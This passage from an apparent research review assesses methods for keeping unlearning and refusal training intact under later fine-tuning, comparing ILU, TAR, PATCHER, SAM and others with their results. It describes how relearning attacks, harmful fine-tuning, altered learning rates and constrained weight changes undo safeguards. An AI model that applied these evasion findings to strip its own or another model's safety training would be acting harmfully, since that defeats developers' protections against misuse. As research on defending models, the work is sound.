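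The way the penalty is estimated could make it stricter in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches of data, which gives the right value on average. Squaring the gradient of a single batch instead would add, on average, the variance of the individual derivatives divided by the batch size. In the example, with the batches of 48 that Wang and colleagues use, the expected penalty would then be about 0.009 instead of zero. It would push the model towards flatter or more accurate predictions on mathematics, but it still wouldn't involve biology.

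### The link with calibration

The idea that IRM is largely about getting confidence right has a basis in published theory. A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.9 turn out to be positive, and likewise for every other probability. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* that if a binary classifier is calibrated in every training environment, its output satisfies the original IRM condition for invariance. Conversely, if a classifier's output satisfies that condition, one fixed adjustment to the output calibrates the classifier in all of those environments.

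IRMv1's penalty captures only part of this. Wald and colleagues trained 100 models on the coloured digits with each of three algorithms. Accuracy in the new environment had a correlation of −0.92 with calibration error in the training environments and −0.59 with the IRMv1 penalty. They also designed a penalty that is zero only if the model is perfectly calibrated in every environment. In the two-bit example, where the scalar version of IRM selects a rule that uses colour, their penalty leads to the invariant rule.

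Replacing ILU's penalty with this stricter one would still not solve the problem. The model in the example above is already perfectly calibrated, because it gives both inputs a probability of 0.881 and their average true rate is 0.881. Calibration depends only on the average over inputs that receive the same probability, but fine-tuning can teach the model to tell those inputs apart.

### What a theorem would need

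Wang and colleagues do not prove that ILU protects a model and leave a deeper theoretical understanding to future work. A real theorem would first have to state its adaptation class, for instance all runs of at most K steps of size η on tasks from some specified family. Let T be the loss on the new task and S the safety loss. Suppose that everywhere such a run can take the weights,

- ∇S·∇T is at least −δ, so that the two gradients never conflict by more than a small amount;
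- the length of ∇T is at most G;
- the curvature of S is at most L in every direction.

Each step then raises S by at most ηδ + η²LG²/2, and after K steps

S(after) ≤ S(before) + Kηδ + Kη²LG²/2.

The bound is simple, but it is hard to show that its conditions hold. ILU's penalty depends on the weights before release and includes neither the gradient of S nor any curvature. Measuring the overlap between gradients once, before release, would also not be enough, given the instability that *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes.

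The conditions must also hold for every task in the family, but the developer has only a few of them. If each future task loss were a weighted average of the losses already examined, a bound on the overlap would carry over, because the gradient of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gradients. This covers only mixtures of known tasks. The developer could instead assume that future tasks are random draws from the same distribution as the tested ones, and accept a statistical guarantee. If six randomly drawn tasks all left the safety behaviour intact, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 40% of tasks would destroy it. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 tasks without a failure.

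The choice of S matters too. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) points out that a limit on the average loss of safety can hold even when safety falls sharply on a small group of requests. For example, if the limit is 0.1, the loss could rise by 1 on up to a tenth of requests, even if a rise that large is unacceptable on any request.

A theorem in *GR-SAP* (2026) covers a fairly definite but narrow class of adaptations, in which whoever fine-tunes the model mixes synthetic safety examples into the new data. It bounds the loss of safety based on the weight given to those examples and how closely they match the original safety data. This could be useful to a company that runs fine-tuning for its customers. The bound doesn't apply if someone leaves the examples out, and the theorem doesn't show that a model can be prepared in advance for tasks its developer never sees.

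### Invariance applied to refusals

Wang and colleagues suggest extending ILU from unlearning to safety training in general. The closest later work, *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026, a different team), applies invariance to refusals, but across wordings of a request rather than fine-tuning tasks. It treats a plain multiple-choice version of a request and various jailbreak versions as environments. This fits the causal theory much better than ILU does, because only the presentation of the request changes, while the intent behind it and the right response stay the same.

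Even here, the standard approach backfired. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B by reinforcement learning with V-REx, a relative of IRM that penalises the variance of the loss across environments. For two environments with losses R₁ and R₂, the gradient of that penalty is proportional to

(R₁ − R₂)(∇R₁ − ∇R₂).

Training can therefore close the gap by improving the worse environment or by making the better one worse. Without the penalty, the model handled every version correctly for 71% of safety requests like those in training. With the penalty, that share fell to 35%. For requests built in a different way, the share fell from 14% to 9%.

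Wang, Yao and colleagues then fixed the multiple-choice version as an anchor, because simple rules can check its answers reliably, and applied the penalty only to the other versions. The two shares rose to 85% and 61%. This is good evidence that invariance training can make refusals more consistent when the environments share a target and the model can't satisfy the penalty by getting worse. But the experiments only vary the prompts given to a finished model and do not fine-tune it again, so they don't show whether the more consistent refusals would survive a change to the weights.

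## Experiments with invariance training for unlearning

No theorem shows that ILU protects a model, so the evidence for it is experimental. Wang and colleagues ran the main experiment on Zephyr-7B, using the six unrelated fine-tuning tasks that had undone most of RMU's forgetting. They fine-tuned the unlearned model separately on each task until accuracy on that task changed by less than 1% over three passes through the data.

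Wang and colleagues call their main measure "robust accuracy", a confusing name because a higher value means that the model answers fewer biology questions correctly. It is the average of three readings of forget quality taken during fine-tuning, so it can hide a late drop. If forget quality starts at 0.68, stays there for the first two readings and averages 0.65 over all three, the last reading must be 0.59. In their plots, however, forget quality with ILU had dropped only slightly by the end of training.

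### Six unrelated tasks

The table shows averages over the six tasks. "One dataset" means the ILU penalty used only school mathematics, and "three datasets" adds news stories and pronouns.

| Zephyr-7B | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | MMLU before fine-tuning | Accuracy on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.42 | 57.5% | 82.4% |
| RMU with ILU, one dataset | 0.68 | 0.65 | 57.6% | 82.3% |
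| RMU with ILU, three datasets | 0.67 | 0.64 | 57.4% | 81.9% |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.47 | 56.7% | 80.3% |
| NPO with ILU, one dataset | 0.56 | 0.56 | 55.5% | 81.2% |
| NPO with ILU, three datasets | 0.53 | 0.52 | 51.7% | 81.0% |

ILU has a large effect on RMU. During fine-tuning, RMU's average lead over a model that never underwent unlearning was 0.28 with ILU and 0.05 without it. Even on the worst of the six tasks, judging film reviews, the ILU model averaged 0.62. ILU barely reduced the model's general knowledge or its ability to learn the new tasks.

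Robust accuracy rose by 0.09 with NPO, but 0.04 of that gain was present before fine-tuning, so only 0.05 reflects protection against it. Wang and colleagues report no variation between runs, so it is hard to say how much of a difference this small is due to chance. With NPO, using three datasets for the penalty also lowered the MMLU score by five points.

### Exact wording and knowledge

Wang and colleagues also tested ILU with NPO on MUSE, a benchmark for unlearning particular texts. MUSE measures how closely a model reproduces the text (verbatim recall) and how well it answers questions about the content (knowledge recall). Before unlearning, a model trained on BBC news stories scored 58.40 on verbatim recall and 63.90 on knowledge recall.

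NPO lowered verbatim recall of the news to 2.53, but fine-tuning on WinoGrande, the pronoun task, raised it back to 57.27. With ILU, verbatim recall stayed at 0 after the same fine-tuning and was at most 2.07 after fine-tuning on any of the six tasks. Knowledge recall after fine-tuning on WinoGrande was 64.96 without ILU and 48.68 with it.

Knowledge recall in the ILU model was already 46.97 before fine-tuning, so the 48.68 doesn't show that ILU failed. Averaged over the six tasks, recall hardly changed. ILU preserved the effect of unlearning, but unlearning had removed only about a quarter of the model's knowledge recall. The pronoun task also exaggerates the contrast with NPO. Its questions have two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the ILU model reached only 59.0% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for NPO. Some of the ILU model's stability in that run may simply reflect how little it learned.

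The results for the Harry Potter books are less favourable. NPO reduced knowledge recall from 59.40 to 0 both with and without ILU. After fine-tuning, knowledge recall averaged about 35 without ILU and 24 with it. Verbatim recall with ILU stayed at 0 even after fine-tuning, so testing only for exact wording would have missed a substantial recovery of knowledge.

### Relearning

The harshest test in the paper is a relearning attack that trains the model for one pass over 60 samples of the biology text it was meant to forget. Wang and colleagues compared ILU with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which searches for weights where small changes hardly affect the loss.

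| Zephyr-7B | Forget quality before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| RMU with ILU | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| RMU with SAM | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.56 | 0.54 |

ILU helped considerably, but SAM helped more. Wang and colleagues reply that SAM benefits from prior knowledge of the attack, while ILU uses only an unrelated task. This is a reasonable point about how surprising the result is, but it doesn't make the ILU model safer. SAM's advantage also may not hold elsewhere. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports "catastrophic collapse" when a model unlearned with NPO and SAM undergoes a relearning attack.

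Sixty samples are also very few. An attacker who has any of the forgotten material can probably find more of it, and can train on it for more than one pass.

### The comparison with costlier training

Wang and colleagues compared ILU with two other defences on a second model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the same six tasks. Latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations during unlearning, and TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

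| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Forget quality before fine-tuning | Robust accuracy | Training time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.73 | 0.61 | 15 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.72 | 0.64 | 21 |
| TAR | 0.72 | 0.70 | 7,442 |
| NPO with ILU | 0.73 | 0.70 | 118 |

ILU matched TAR with two hours of training instead of five days. This is the best practical reason to use it, at least for developers who worry about customers' harmless fine-tuning. However, TAR is designed to withstand deliberate attacks, which this comparison didn't include. The two methods could perform equally well after fine-tuning on film reviews but very differently after fine-tuning on the biology text the model was meant to forget.

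The claim that unlearning leaves a model just as able to learn new tasks is also less well supported here. The paper reports the untreated model's accuracy on school mathematics as 0.75 and that of the four unlearned models as percentages between 55 and 57. If 0.75 means 75%, the unlearned models all ended nearly 20 points lower. ILU would not be the cause, since plain NPO shows the same deficit.

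### Angles between weight changes

Wang and colleagues explain ILU's success by comparing the directions in which unlearning and fine-tuning change the weights. Let u be the change in the weights from unlearning, f the change from fine-tuning the original model, and v the change from fine-tuning the unlearned model. The cosine of the angle between two changes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if opposite.

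| Cosine of the angle between | NPO | NPO with ILU |
|---|---|---|
| u and f | −0.92 | −0.64 |
| v and u | −0.41 | 0.09 |
| v and f | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Their explanation relies mostly on the middle row. After NPO, fine-tuning moves the weights partly back along the path that unlearning took, but after NPO with ILU, it moves them almost at right angles to that path, so it should undo less of the unlearning.

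In the last row, however, ILU does worse than NPO by Wang and colleagues' own standard. They treat a positive cosine between v and f as a sign that the model is drifting back towards its state before unlearning.

The angles also leave out how far the weights move. The share of u that fine-tuning reverses is

−cos(v, u) · |v| / |u|,

where |v| and |u| are the lengths of the two changes. With a cosine of −0.41, fine-tuning reverses 41% of u if the lengths are equal, but only about 4% if v is a tenth as long. Even the right share would not settle the matter, because a few directions can matter far more for behaviour than all the others. And the analysis covers only NPO, although ILU made a much bigger difference to RMU.

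### Was the model stationary?

ILU is meant to keep the model stationary under fine-tuning. But RMU with ILU learned school mathematics, the task used for the penalty, about as well as RMU alone (42.0% accuracy compared with 42.4%), so the model's weights must have moved.

The ILU penalty gave no visible extra protection against fine-tuning on mathematics, the one task used to train with it. This counts against even the weaker idea that ILU makes the model closer to stationary on mathematics than on other tasks, since forgetting should then survive mathematics best. Robust accuracy for RMU with ILU was 0.64 on mathematics and averaged 0.65 on the other five tasks. On MUSE, the ILU models forgot least after fine-tuning on mathematics, with knowledge recall of 49.97 for the news stories and 31.47 for the books, the highest of the six tasks in both cases. Mathematics may just be a harsh task,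 since it also did a lot of damage without ILU.

### A smoother loss surface

A smoother loss surface would fit these results better. If the penalty happens to steer unlearning towards weights around which the forget loss is fairly flat, any modest change to the weights would do little harm, whichever task caused it. This would explain why the protection is so similar across the six tasks, and why ILU also helps against relearning, which stationarity on mathematics gives no reason to expect. Wang and colleagues mention smoothness only in passing and do not report measuring it.

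Other researchers have made unlearning more resistant without an invariance penalty. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) kept the unlearning loss but gave the optimiser coarser information about the gradient. The most resistant models came from an optimiser that estimates gradients from loss values instead of computing them, but they were also the least useful. Among the methods that compute gradients, the best was randomised smoothing, which is closely related to the search for flat regions.

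*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) emphasises plateaus, or flat regions of the loss. It tested relearning on Zephyr-7B with up to 60 samples of forgotten biology text. Forget quality fell to 0.37 with plain NPO but only to 0.64 with the new method. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, plain NPO also ended at 0.37, and NPO with ILU ended at 0.50. The comparison between the papers is rough because plain NPO started at 0.74 in the newer one and at 0.52 in the older one.

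These results show that a model can resist relearning without invariance training, but they don't prove that ILU works by flattening the loss. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers another geometric account. It divides a model's internal representations into dominant components, along which they vary most, and minor ones. Under four unlearning losses, unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, which were also the ones relearning restored most fully. ILU might work by shifting the change to the minor components.

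Two experiments would help decide between these accounts. The first would measure the curvature of the forget loss with and without the penalty. The second would compute the penalty on shuffled or meaningless text. If that version of the penalty protected the model equally well, invariance across real tasks could not explain the protection.

### A second test by an overlapping team

No independent replication of ILU seems to exist. The closest is a benchmark, *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), but three of its five authors also worked on ILU. It tested twelve unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including NPO with the ILU penalty. One set of tests fine-tuned the models for 250 steps on mathematics, film reviews or natural language inference, and another fine-tuned them for 100 steps on the forgotten text.

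The ILU penalty and SAM each made NPO more resistant to both relearning and unrelated fine-tuning; of the two, relearning did more damage. The ILU result supports the original finding for NPO, but the benchmark did not include RMU with ILU, the combination with the largest reported gain.

That gain may depend a good deal on the choice of model. Fan and colleagues also ran plain RMU and plain NPO on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. Converted to forget quality, the results were:

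| Qwen2.5-14B | Before | After mathematics | After sentence inference | After film reviews | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| NPO | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

On the unrelated tasks, plain RMU did about as well on the larger model as RMU with ILU had done on Zephyr-7B. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable because their fine-tuning recipes differed. Still, RMU clearly doesn't always collapse as it did on Zephyr-7B, and ILU can't add much where RMU is already stable. Neither method withstood relearning on the larger model, however.

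### Resistance through damage

A model can also resist relearning because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) attacked eleven unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found that some regained little of the forgotten knowledge only because their general behaviour had collapsed. A version made with RMU, whose changes were mostly confined to the forgotten subject, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy.

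Zephyr-7B's scores on MMLU and the new tasks held up after ILU, so the method did not cause a general collapse. But MMLU is a multiple-choice test, and Fan and colleagues show that such tests can miss serious damage. Qwen2.5-14B had similar MMLU scores after unlearning with NPO (72%) and RMU (76%), but when it had to write out answers to school mathematics problems, it scored 0% after NPO and 90% after RMU.

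Wang and colleagues' examples suggest more localised damage. They gave fine-tuned models the openings of two texts, one about the spread of herpes and one about the development of mRNA vaccines. Models unlearned without ILU continued in fluent English, while those unlearned with ILU produced strings of symbols or repeated a few words, which Wang and colleagues count as success. Both subjects are ordinary public health, so at least in these examples ILU preserved a general inability to write about biology. A customer with a medical application would regard that as a fault and want to train it away.

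### Conditions not yet tested

Wang and colleagues tested ILU only on unlearning, not on refusals, and their largest model has eight billion parameters. Each fine-tuning run covers a single task, while different people may fine-tune a model in real use several times. Small losses could add up over these rounds, or grow faster if early rounds move the weights into a region more sensitive to further fine-tuning.

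Nor did anyone in these experiments search for the fine-tuning recipe that damages ILU most, as a determined attacker would.

The six tasks also don't include anything between film reviews and the forgotten text about pathogens. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested such a case by fine-tuning on harmless papers about biology and virology. Its own method, K-FADE, was the most resistant to training on Wikipedia text but remained vulnerable to training on related documents. The paper concludes that none of the methods it tested is robust to fine-tuning attacks. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can, with little compute, add the weight change from unlearning again afterwards. This lowered WMDP biology scores even when the model had been trained on the forgotten text itself.

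### Image models

Image generators lose safety training similarly. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) applied eleven safety methods, none with an invariance penalty, to Stable Diffusion models and then fine-tuned the models on harmless images. The results depended heavily on the kind of data. ESD, a well-known method, had a robustness score of 0.68 after training on general images and 0.23 after training with Arabic captions. These scores are useful mainly for ranking, because they don't match the paper's formula. Under that formula an unchanged model should score 0.5, yet a method that began with almost no harmful images scored 1.0 in one test. The lower score with Arabic captions is still a reason for caution about ILU, since all six of Wang and colleagues' tasks are in English.

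*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) proposes ResAlign, the closest counterpart to ILU for images. ResAlign simulates fine-tuning during unlearning and penalises any resulting increase in harmfulness, an approach that Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid. Unlike ILU's penalty, ResAlign's therefore includes the behaviour that the developer wants to protect.

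In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method, SHACE. It identifies the attention heads (components that combine information from different parts of the input) that change least during ordinary fine-tuning, then removes a concept without altering those heads. In one test, they removed the concept of guns from a model and fine-tuned it on four pictures of a dog. The success rate of an attack with adversarial prompts rose from 10% to 16% with SHACE, and from 36% to 56% with ResAlign. After fine-tuning with two other methods, which were not used to choose the heads, the rates were 18% and 20% for SHACE and 48% both times for ResAlign.

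The choice of heads may matter less for persistence than the paper suggests. When all the heads could change, the attack's success rate rose from 4% to 44% after fine-tuning. When 30 randomly chosen heads stayed fixed, it rose only from 34% to 42%, nearly as small an increase as with the stable heads. Choosing stable heads mainly made the initial removal more effective. The paper acknowledges that SHACE, like other methods that remove concepts by changing weights, offers no general guarantee against someone who trains the model on the removed concept.

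## Other training methods that aim at resistance to fine-tuning

ILU's penalty depends only on how well the model fits an unrelated task, so its effect on safety behaviour is indirect. Other training methods target that behaviour directly, but they still rely on assumptions about future fine-tuning. Some assume it will resemble attacks the developer has simulated, and others assume it will change the weights only slightly or use mostly harmful data. Several work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning accepts certain limits.

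### Simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* introduced tampering attack resistance (TAR). The developer starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning, and then runs one training loop inside another. In each step of the outer loop, the developer

1. copies the current model and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps on harmful data, as an attacker would, and does the same for other kinds of attack;
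2. computes a tamper-resistance loss on each attacked copy;
3. computes a retain loss on the unattacked model, using ordinary text;
4. adjusts the unattacked model's weights to lower both losses, and discards the copies.

In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where E is the average over the simulated attacks and the two λs are weights. An exact gradient would have to track how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting point. TAR instead treats each attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + Δ, and applies the gradient it finds at the attacked weights to the original ones.

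For hazardous knowledge, TAR uses an L_TR that rewards high entropy, so the attacked copy learns to spread its guesses about the next word of the harmful text as evenly as possible. With this loss, the defence eventually held along the whole simulated attack. The more obvious choice, the attacker's own loss with the sign reversed, taught the model to make the attacker's loss explode during the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

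The main test applied up to 26 attacks to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each lasting 500 steps by default. The table shows average accuracy on the WMDP questions after the attacks and accuracy on other subjects before the attacks. Guessing gives 25% on the WMDP questions.

| WMDP subject | No safeguard, attacked | RMU, attacked | TAR, attacked | Other subjects, no safeguard | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
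| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, TAR resisted these attacks far better than RMU did, but it lowered scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points, compared with about one point for RMU. Some attacks still succeeded. In biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% or below, while six raised it above 50% and one reached 68%. TAR was weaker against some LoRA-style attacks and against learning rates unlike those in the simulated attacks. The paper argues that developers could patch such gaps by adding the missing attacks to the simulation.

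TAR made refusals only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. After five fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against TAR, compared with 72.5% against the model with ordinary refusal training. The 63.9% figure is from the paper's table; its text gives 61.7%. TAR's score on a conversation test fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

The claim for TAR has also narrowed. The 2024 preprint reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the version published at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference, claims only "hundreds of steps". Under the later wording, the adaptation class is limited to around 500 steps and to recipes not too far from the simulated ones. TAR needs no cooperation from whoever fine-tunes the model.

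### Longer simulations

If the simulated attack is much shorter than the real one, the developer trains against the wrong shift in the weights. Longer simulations are expensive, however, because TAR runs new ones for every outer step. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a cheaper method, PATCHER, which uses each simulated attack many times. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to minimise

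α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ),

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful requests and α is 0.5. The model thus learns to answer safely both as it is and with the attack added to its weights. PATCHER repeats the cycle 15 times, which takes 4,500 attack steps in total. A new 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would have taken 4.5 million.

The paper supports this with a bound on the relative error in the defender's gradient:

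error ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + terms of order η².

Here η is the step size, T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and the simulated attack, M₋ and M₊ bound the curvature of the attacker's and the defender's losses, and G is a constant relating their gradients. Longer simulations shrink the second term in the bracket. The first term remains even when the lengths match, because the method does not account for how the attack depends on its starting point. Reusing δ adds only an error of order η². But the theory assumes that the defender knows the attacker's data and learning rate, and both matter a great deal.

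In the main experiment, an attacker trained all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 school mathematics problems. The table shows the share of harmful requests to which the model then gave a fully harmful answer, averaged over three sets of requests. Each row after the first shows the result of changing one part of the attack.

| Attack | Ordinary safety training | PATCHER |
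|---|---|---|
| Default, with a learning rate of 0.00001 | 51% | 21% |
| Learning rate of 0.00002 | 57% | 45% |
| Learning rate of 0.00005 | 80% | 64% |
| A different optimiser, RMSProp | 56% | 45% |
| Harmful examples from another source, Toxic-DPO | 57% | 48% |

PATCHER works well against the attack it simulates, but an attacker can remove much of the benefit by changing a single setting. Simulating 50 steps of the attack gave little protection, and results improved quickly up to 300 steps before levelling off. Reusing each δ did more harm than expected from the second-order term. Using it for 1,000 steps instead of 500 raised the attack success rate on one set of requests from 11% to 18%.

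Training with PATCHER took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training. The protected model could still learn mathematics. On the larger Llama-3-8B, PATCHER also reduced the attacker's success rate on the same set of requests, from 91% to 56%.

### Flat regions of the loss

A developer who doesn't want to guess the attacker's recipe can try to protect the model against every small change in the weights. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) minimises the worst safety loss near the current weights:

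minimise over θ: the maximum of S(θ + δ) over all δ of length at most ρ.

Finding the true maximum takes too much computation, so SAM takes one step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. Each update needs two gradient computations instead of one.

At a minimum of S, the worst shift of length ρ raises the loss by about ½ρ²λmax, where λmax is the largest curvature in any direction. SAM therefore mainly reduces curvature in the sharpest direction. Under random noise, however, the average rise in loss is proportional to the sum of the curvatures. Suppose one direction has curvature 100 and 1,000 others have curvature 1. Reducing the 100 to 1 lowers the maximum by 99% but lowers the sum, 1,100, by only 9%. A model can thus become much safer against the worst small change while barely improving its tolerance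 of random noise.

SAM's adaptation class contains all weight changes shorter than ρ, whatever their purpose, and SAM doesn't need the cooperation of the person who fine-tunes. But fine-tuning may move the weights much further than ρ. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SAM protected unlearning better than ILU did against a short relearning attack. The evidence is less encouraging for refusals and longer attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* compared PATCHER with two defences that use ideas from SAM: Vaccine, which trains against small shifts in internal activations, and Booster, which simulates a single harmful step. On the AdvBench requests, the default attack succeeded 73% of the time against Vaccine and 57% against Booster, compared with 56% against ordinary safety training.

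Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations themselves. For each training example, it searches for the shift ε in the internal state h that does the most harm, within a length limit, and then trains the model to behave safely despite it:

minimise over θ: the maximum of S(h + ε; θ) over all ε of length at most e.

If a layer computes h = Wz from its input z, then changing W by ΔW shifts h by ΔWz, whose length is at most ‖ΔW‖ · ‖z‖. A model that tolerates every shift in h of length up to e therefore also tolerates any change to W of size up to e/‖z‖. But this doesn't guarantee resistance to fine-tuning, because fine-tuning usually also changes the later layers, which determine what the model does with h, and the training finds only an approximate worst-case shift.

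Latent adversarial training mainly aims to protect against inputs that cause bad behaviour. In the PATCHER experiments, an automated jailbreak method called PAIR succeeded 96% of the time against models with ordinary safety training and 55% of the time against models with latent adversarial training. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the method made unlearning only slightly more resistant to unrelated fine-tuning, but it added little overhead.

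### Random probes instead of gradients

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, look for flat regions with a different optimiser. After ordinary safety training, they add a few steps of "zeroth-order" optimisation, which estimates the gradient from loss values alone:

g = [S(θ + βv) − S(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v,

where v is a random direction and β sets the size of the probe. On average, these steps reduce the loss of a model with random noise in its weights. Liu and colleagues measure fragility as the average of S(θ + ρv) minus S(θ), and prove that one sufficiently small zeroth-order step is expected to reduce this gap if ordinary training has fully converged. At such a point the gradient of S is zero, so a small step hardly changes S itself, but it can still lower the average loss nearby.

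They first measured which layers are most sensitive to noise and to compression, and restricted the extra steps to those layers. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after compressing its weights and activations to four bits per number. A moderation model judged 37.0% of its answers to harmful requests unsafe. A hundred steps of ordinary safety training before compression reduced this to 25.0%, and the zeroth-order steps reduced it further to 17.7%. The extra steps lengthened training by 13% and hardly affected general ability.

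The results for noise in the weights are puzzling, because the method trains against this noise. At the strongest noise level, two measures of unsafe answers fell by about one percentage point and the third rose by about one. When Liu and colleagues left out layer selection, none of the three changed.

Their main tests don't include fine-tuning. Fine-tuning follows a gradient, whereas compression and random noise disturb a model in no particular direction. *Downgrade to Upgrade* found that zeroth-order methods made unlearning more resistant to relearning, but whether a few zeroth-order steps would protect refusals from fine-tuning is an open question.

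### Making harmful training damage the model

In *SDD*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe a "self-degraded" model that is meant to work normally until someone fine-tunes it on harmful data. It is then meant to lose its general abilities, which would make it of little use to an attacker.

The training set pairs each of about 8,000 harmful requests with a good answer to an unrelated question, so a request for help with a crime might be paired with instructions for making coffee. If a similarity test found an answer too close to the request, another was drawn. The model was then fine-tuned on the pairs in the usual way.

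To explain why this should work, Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as maximising

P(y_c is preferred to y_o, given x),

where x is a harmful request, y_c is the attacker's answer and y_o is the answer the model would have given before. Raising this probability makes y_o less likely. Since y_o is now well-written, helpful text, they argue that the attack must damage the model's ability to produce such text.

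The conclusion doesn't follow from the formula. An attack can teach a model to stop giving coffee recipes in reply to harmful requests without removing its ability to answer questions about coffee. The paper also has a theorem that uses the distinction between invariant and spurious features from the literature on invariant risk minimization. The theorem shows that general ability declines in some settings of a simplified model, but not that the training produces those settings. SDD itself uses neither environments nor an invariance penalty.

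However, the experiments do show a collapse. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, 80.0% of the answers from an unprotected Llama-2-7b-chat got the worst harmfulness grade, compared with none from the protected model. The protected model's score on MMLU fell from 47.0% to 29.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. When it was fine-tuned on ordinary conversations instead, its score rose to 49.1%, so the defence did not visibly disadvantage harmless users. On Llama-2-7b, which had no earlier safety training, the protection was only partial, with 18.1% of answers getting the worst grade, compared with 43.3% without it.

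SDD needs no cooperation after release, but its adaptation class is narrow because the main attacks use only harmful data. An attacker could mix in ordinary instructions, which would reward the model for keeping its abilities, and the PATCHER experiments show that such a mixture is natural. SDD may also pose a risk to legitimate users whose data look harmful, such as a company that trains a model to recognise abuse.

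The protected model also responds to harmful requests by answering a different question rather than refusing. Chen and colleagues offer a variant that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer. In their tests, this variant was about as resistant to fine-tuning as the original.

### Limits that harmful training can satisfy

Companies that fine-tune models for customers can impose limits during training. Common limits keep the weights close to those of the original model, block updates in directions that look harmful, or keep internal representations from drifting. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether harmful behaviour could return while such limits held. Its harmful score is the percentage of answers that a moderation model classifies as harmful.

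They trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights within a distance of 1 from the original. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks moved the weights by more than 2. Between steps 60 and 600 of the harmful training, the distance fell from 0.90 to 0.88, but the harmful score rose from 8 to 73. The weights were still changing, but their distance from the original stayed nearly constant.

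A certificate that guarantees safe behaviour within some radius of the released weights can't be valid for this model at a radius of 0.88 or more, because there is a harmful model at that distance. Any valid radius would therefore be too small to cover the harmless fine-tuning in the same test. Very small radii could still be valid, but like those derived from random noise, they allow hardly any training. Distance also doesn't work as a warning sign, because models at nearly the same distance scored 8 and 73.

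Lu and colleagues tested limits on the direction of weight changes with a restricted form of LoRA. The change to a weight matrix was BAᵀ, where A is a fixed random vector and only the vector B is trained. Harmful behaviour returned in every trial. They conclude that harmful directions exist throughout the space of weights, so blocking a few leaves many others.

That is compatible with the finding that most random directions are harmless, because fixing A does not fix the direction. For a matrix with 4,096 outputs, B still has 4,096 adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to fit the harmful data. A random subspace with thousands of dimensions can easily contain a harmful point, even though a single random direction is very unlikely to be harmful. A guarantee based on blocking directions would have to show that the remaining subspace contains no harmful point.

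The test of internal representations had a similar result. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift in the representations stayed at about 35, less than in harmless fine-tuning, while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Limiting total drift does little to limit drift in the few directions that matter for refusal. For example, if a shift of length 5 in one direction were enough to stop a refusal, it would account for only 2% of the squared length of a drift of 35.

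This shows that a small total change in weights or representations is poor evidence of safety. Limiting such changes may still work, but a useful limit has to apply to something that determines the model's answer.

### Anchoring the final state

Lu and colleagues' own method, safety bottleneck regularization, limits the last internal state before the model chooses a word. The model scores each possible next word t as h·wₜ, where h is this final state and wₜ is a fixed list of numbers for that word. If h stays where it was when the model refused, the scores stay the same too, whatever has happened in the earlier layers. The method records the final state h_ref for a few harmful requests (the "anchors") before fine-tuning, and then minimises

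L_task(θ) + λ · average over the anchors of ‖h(θ) − h_ref‖².

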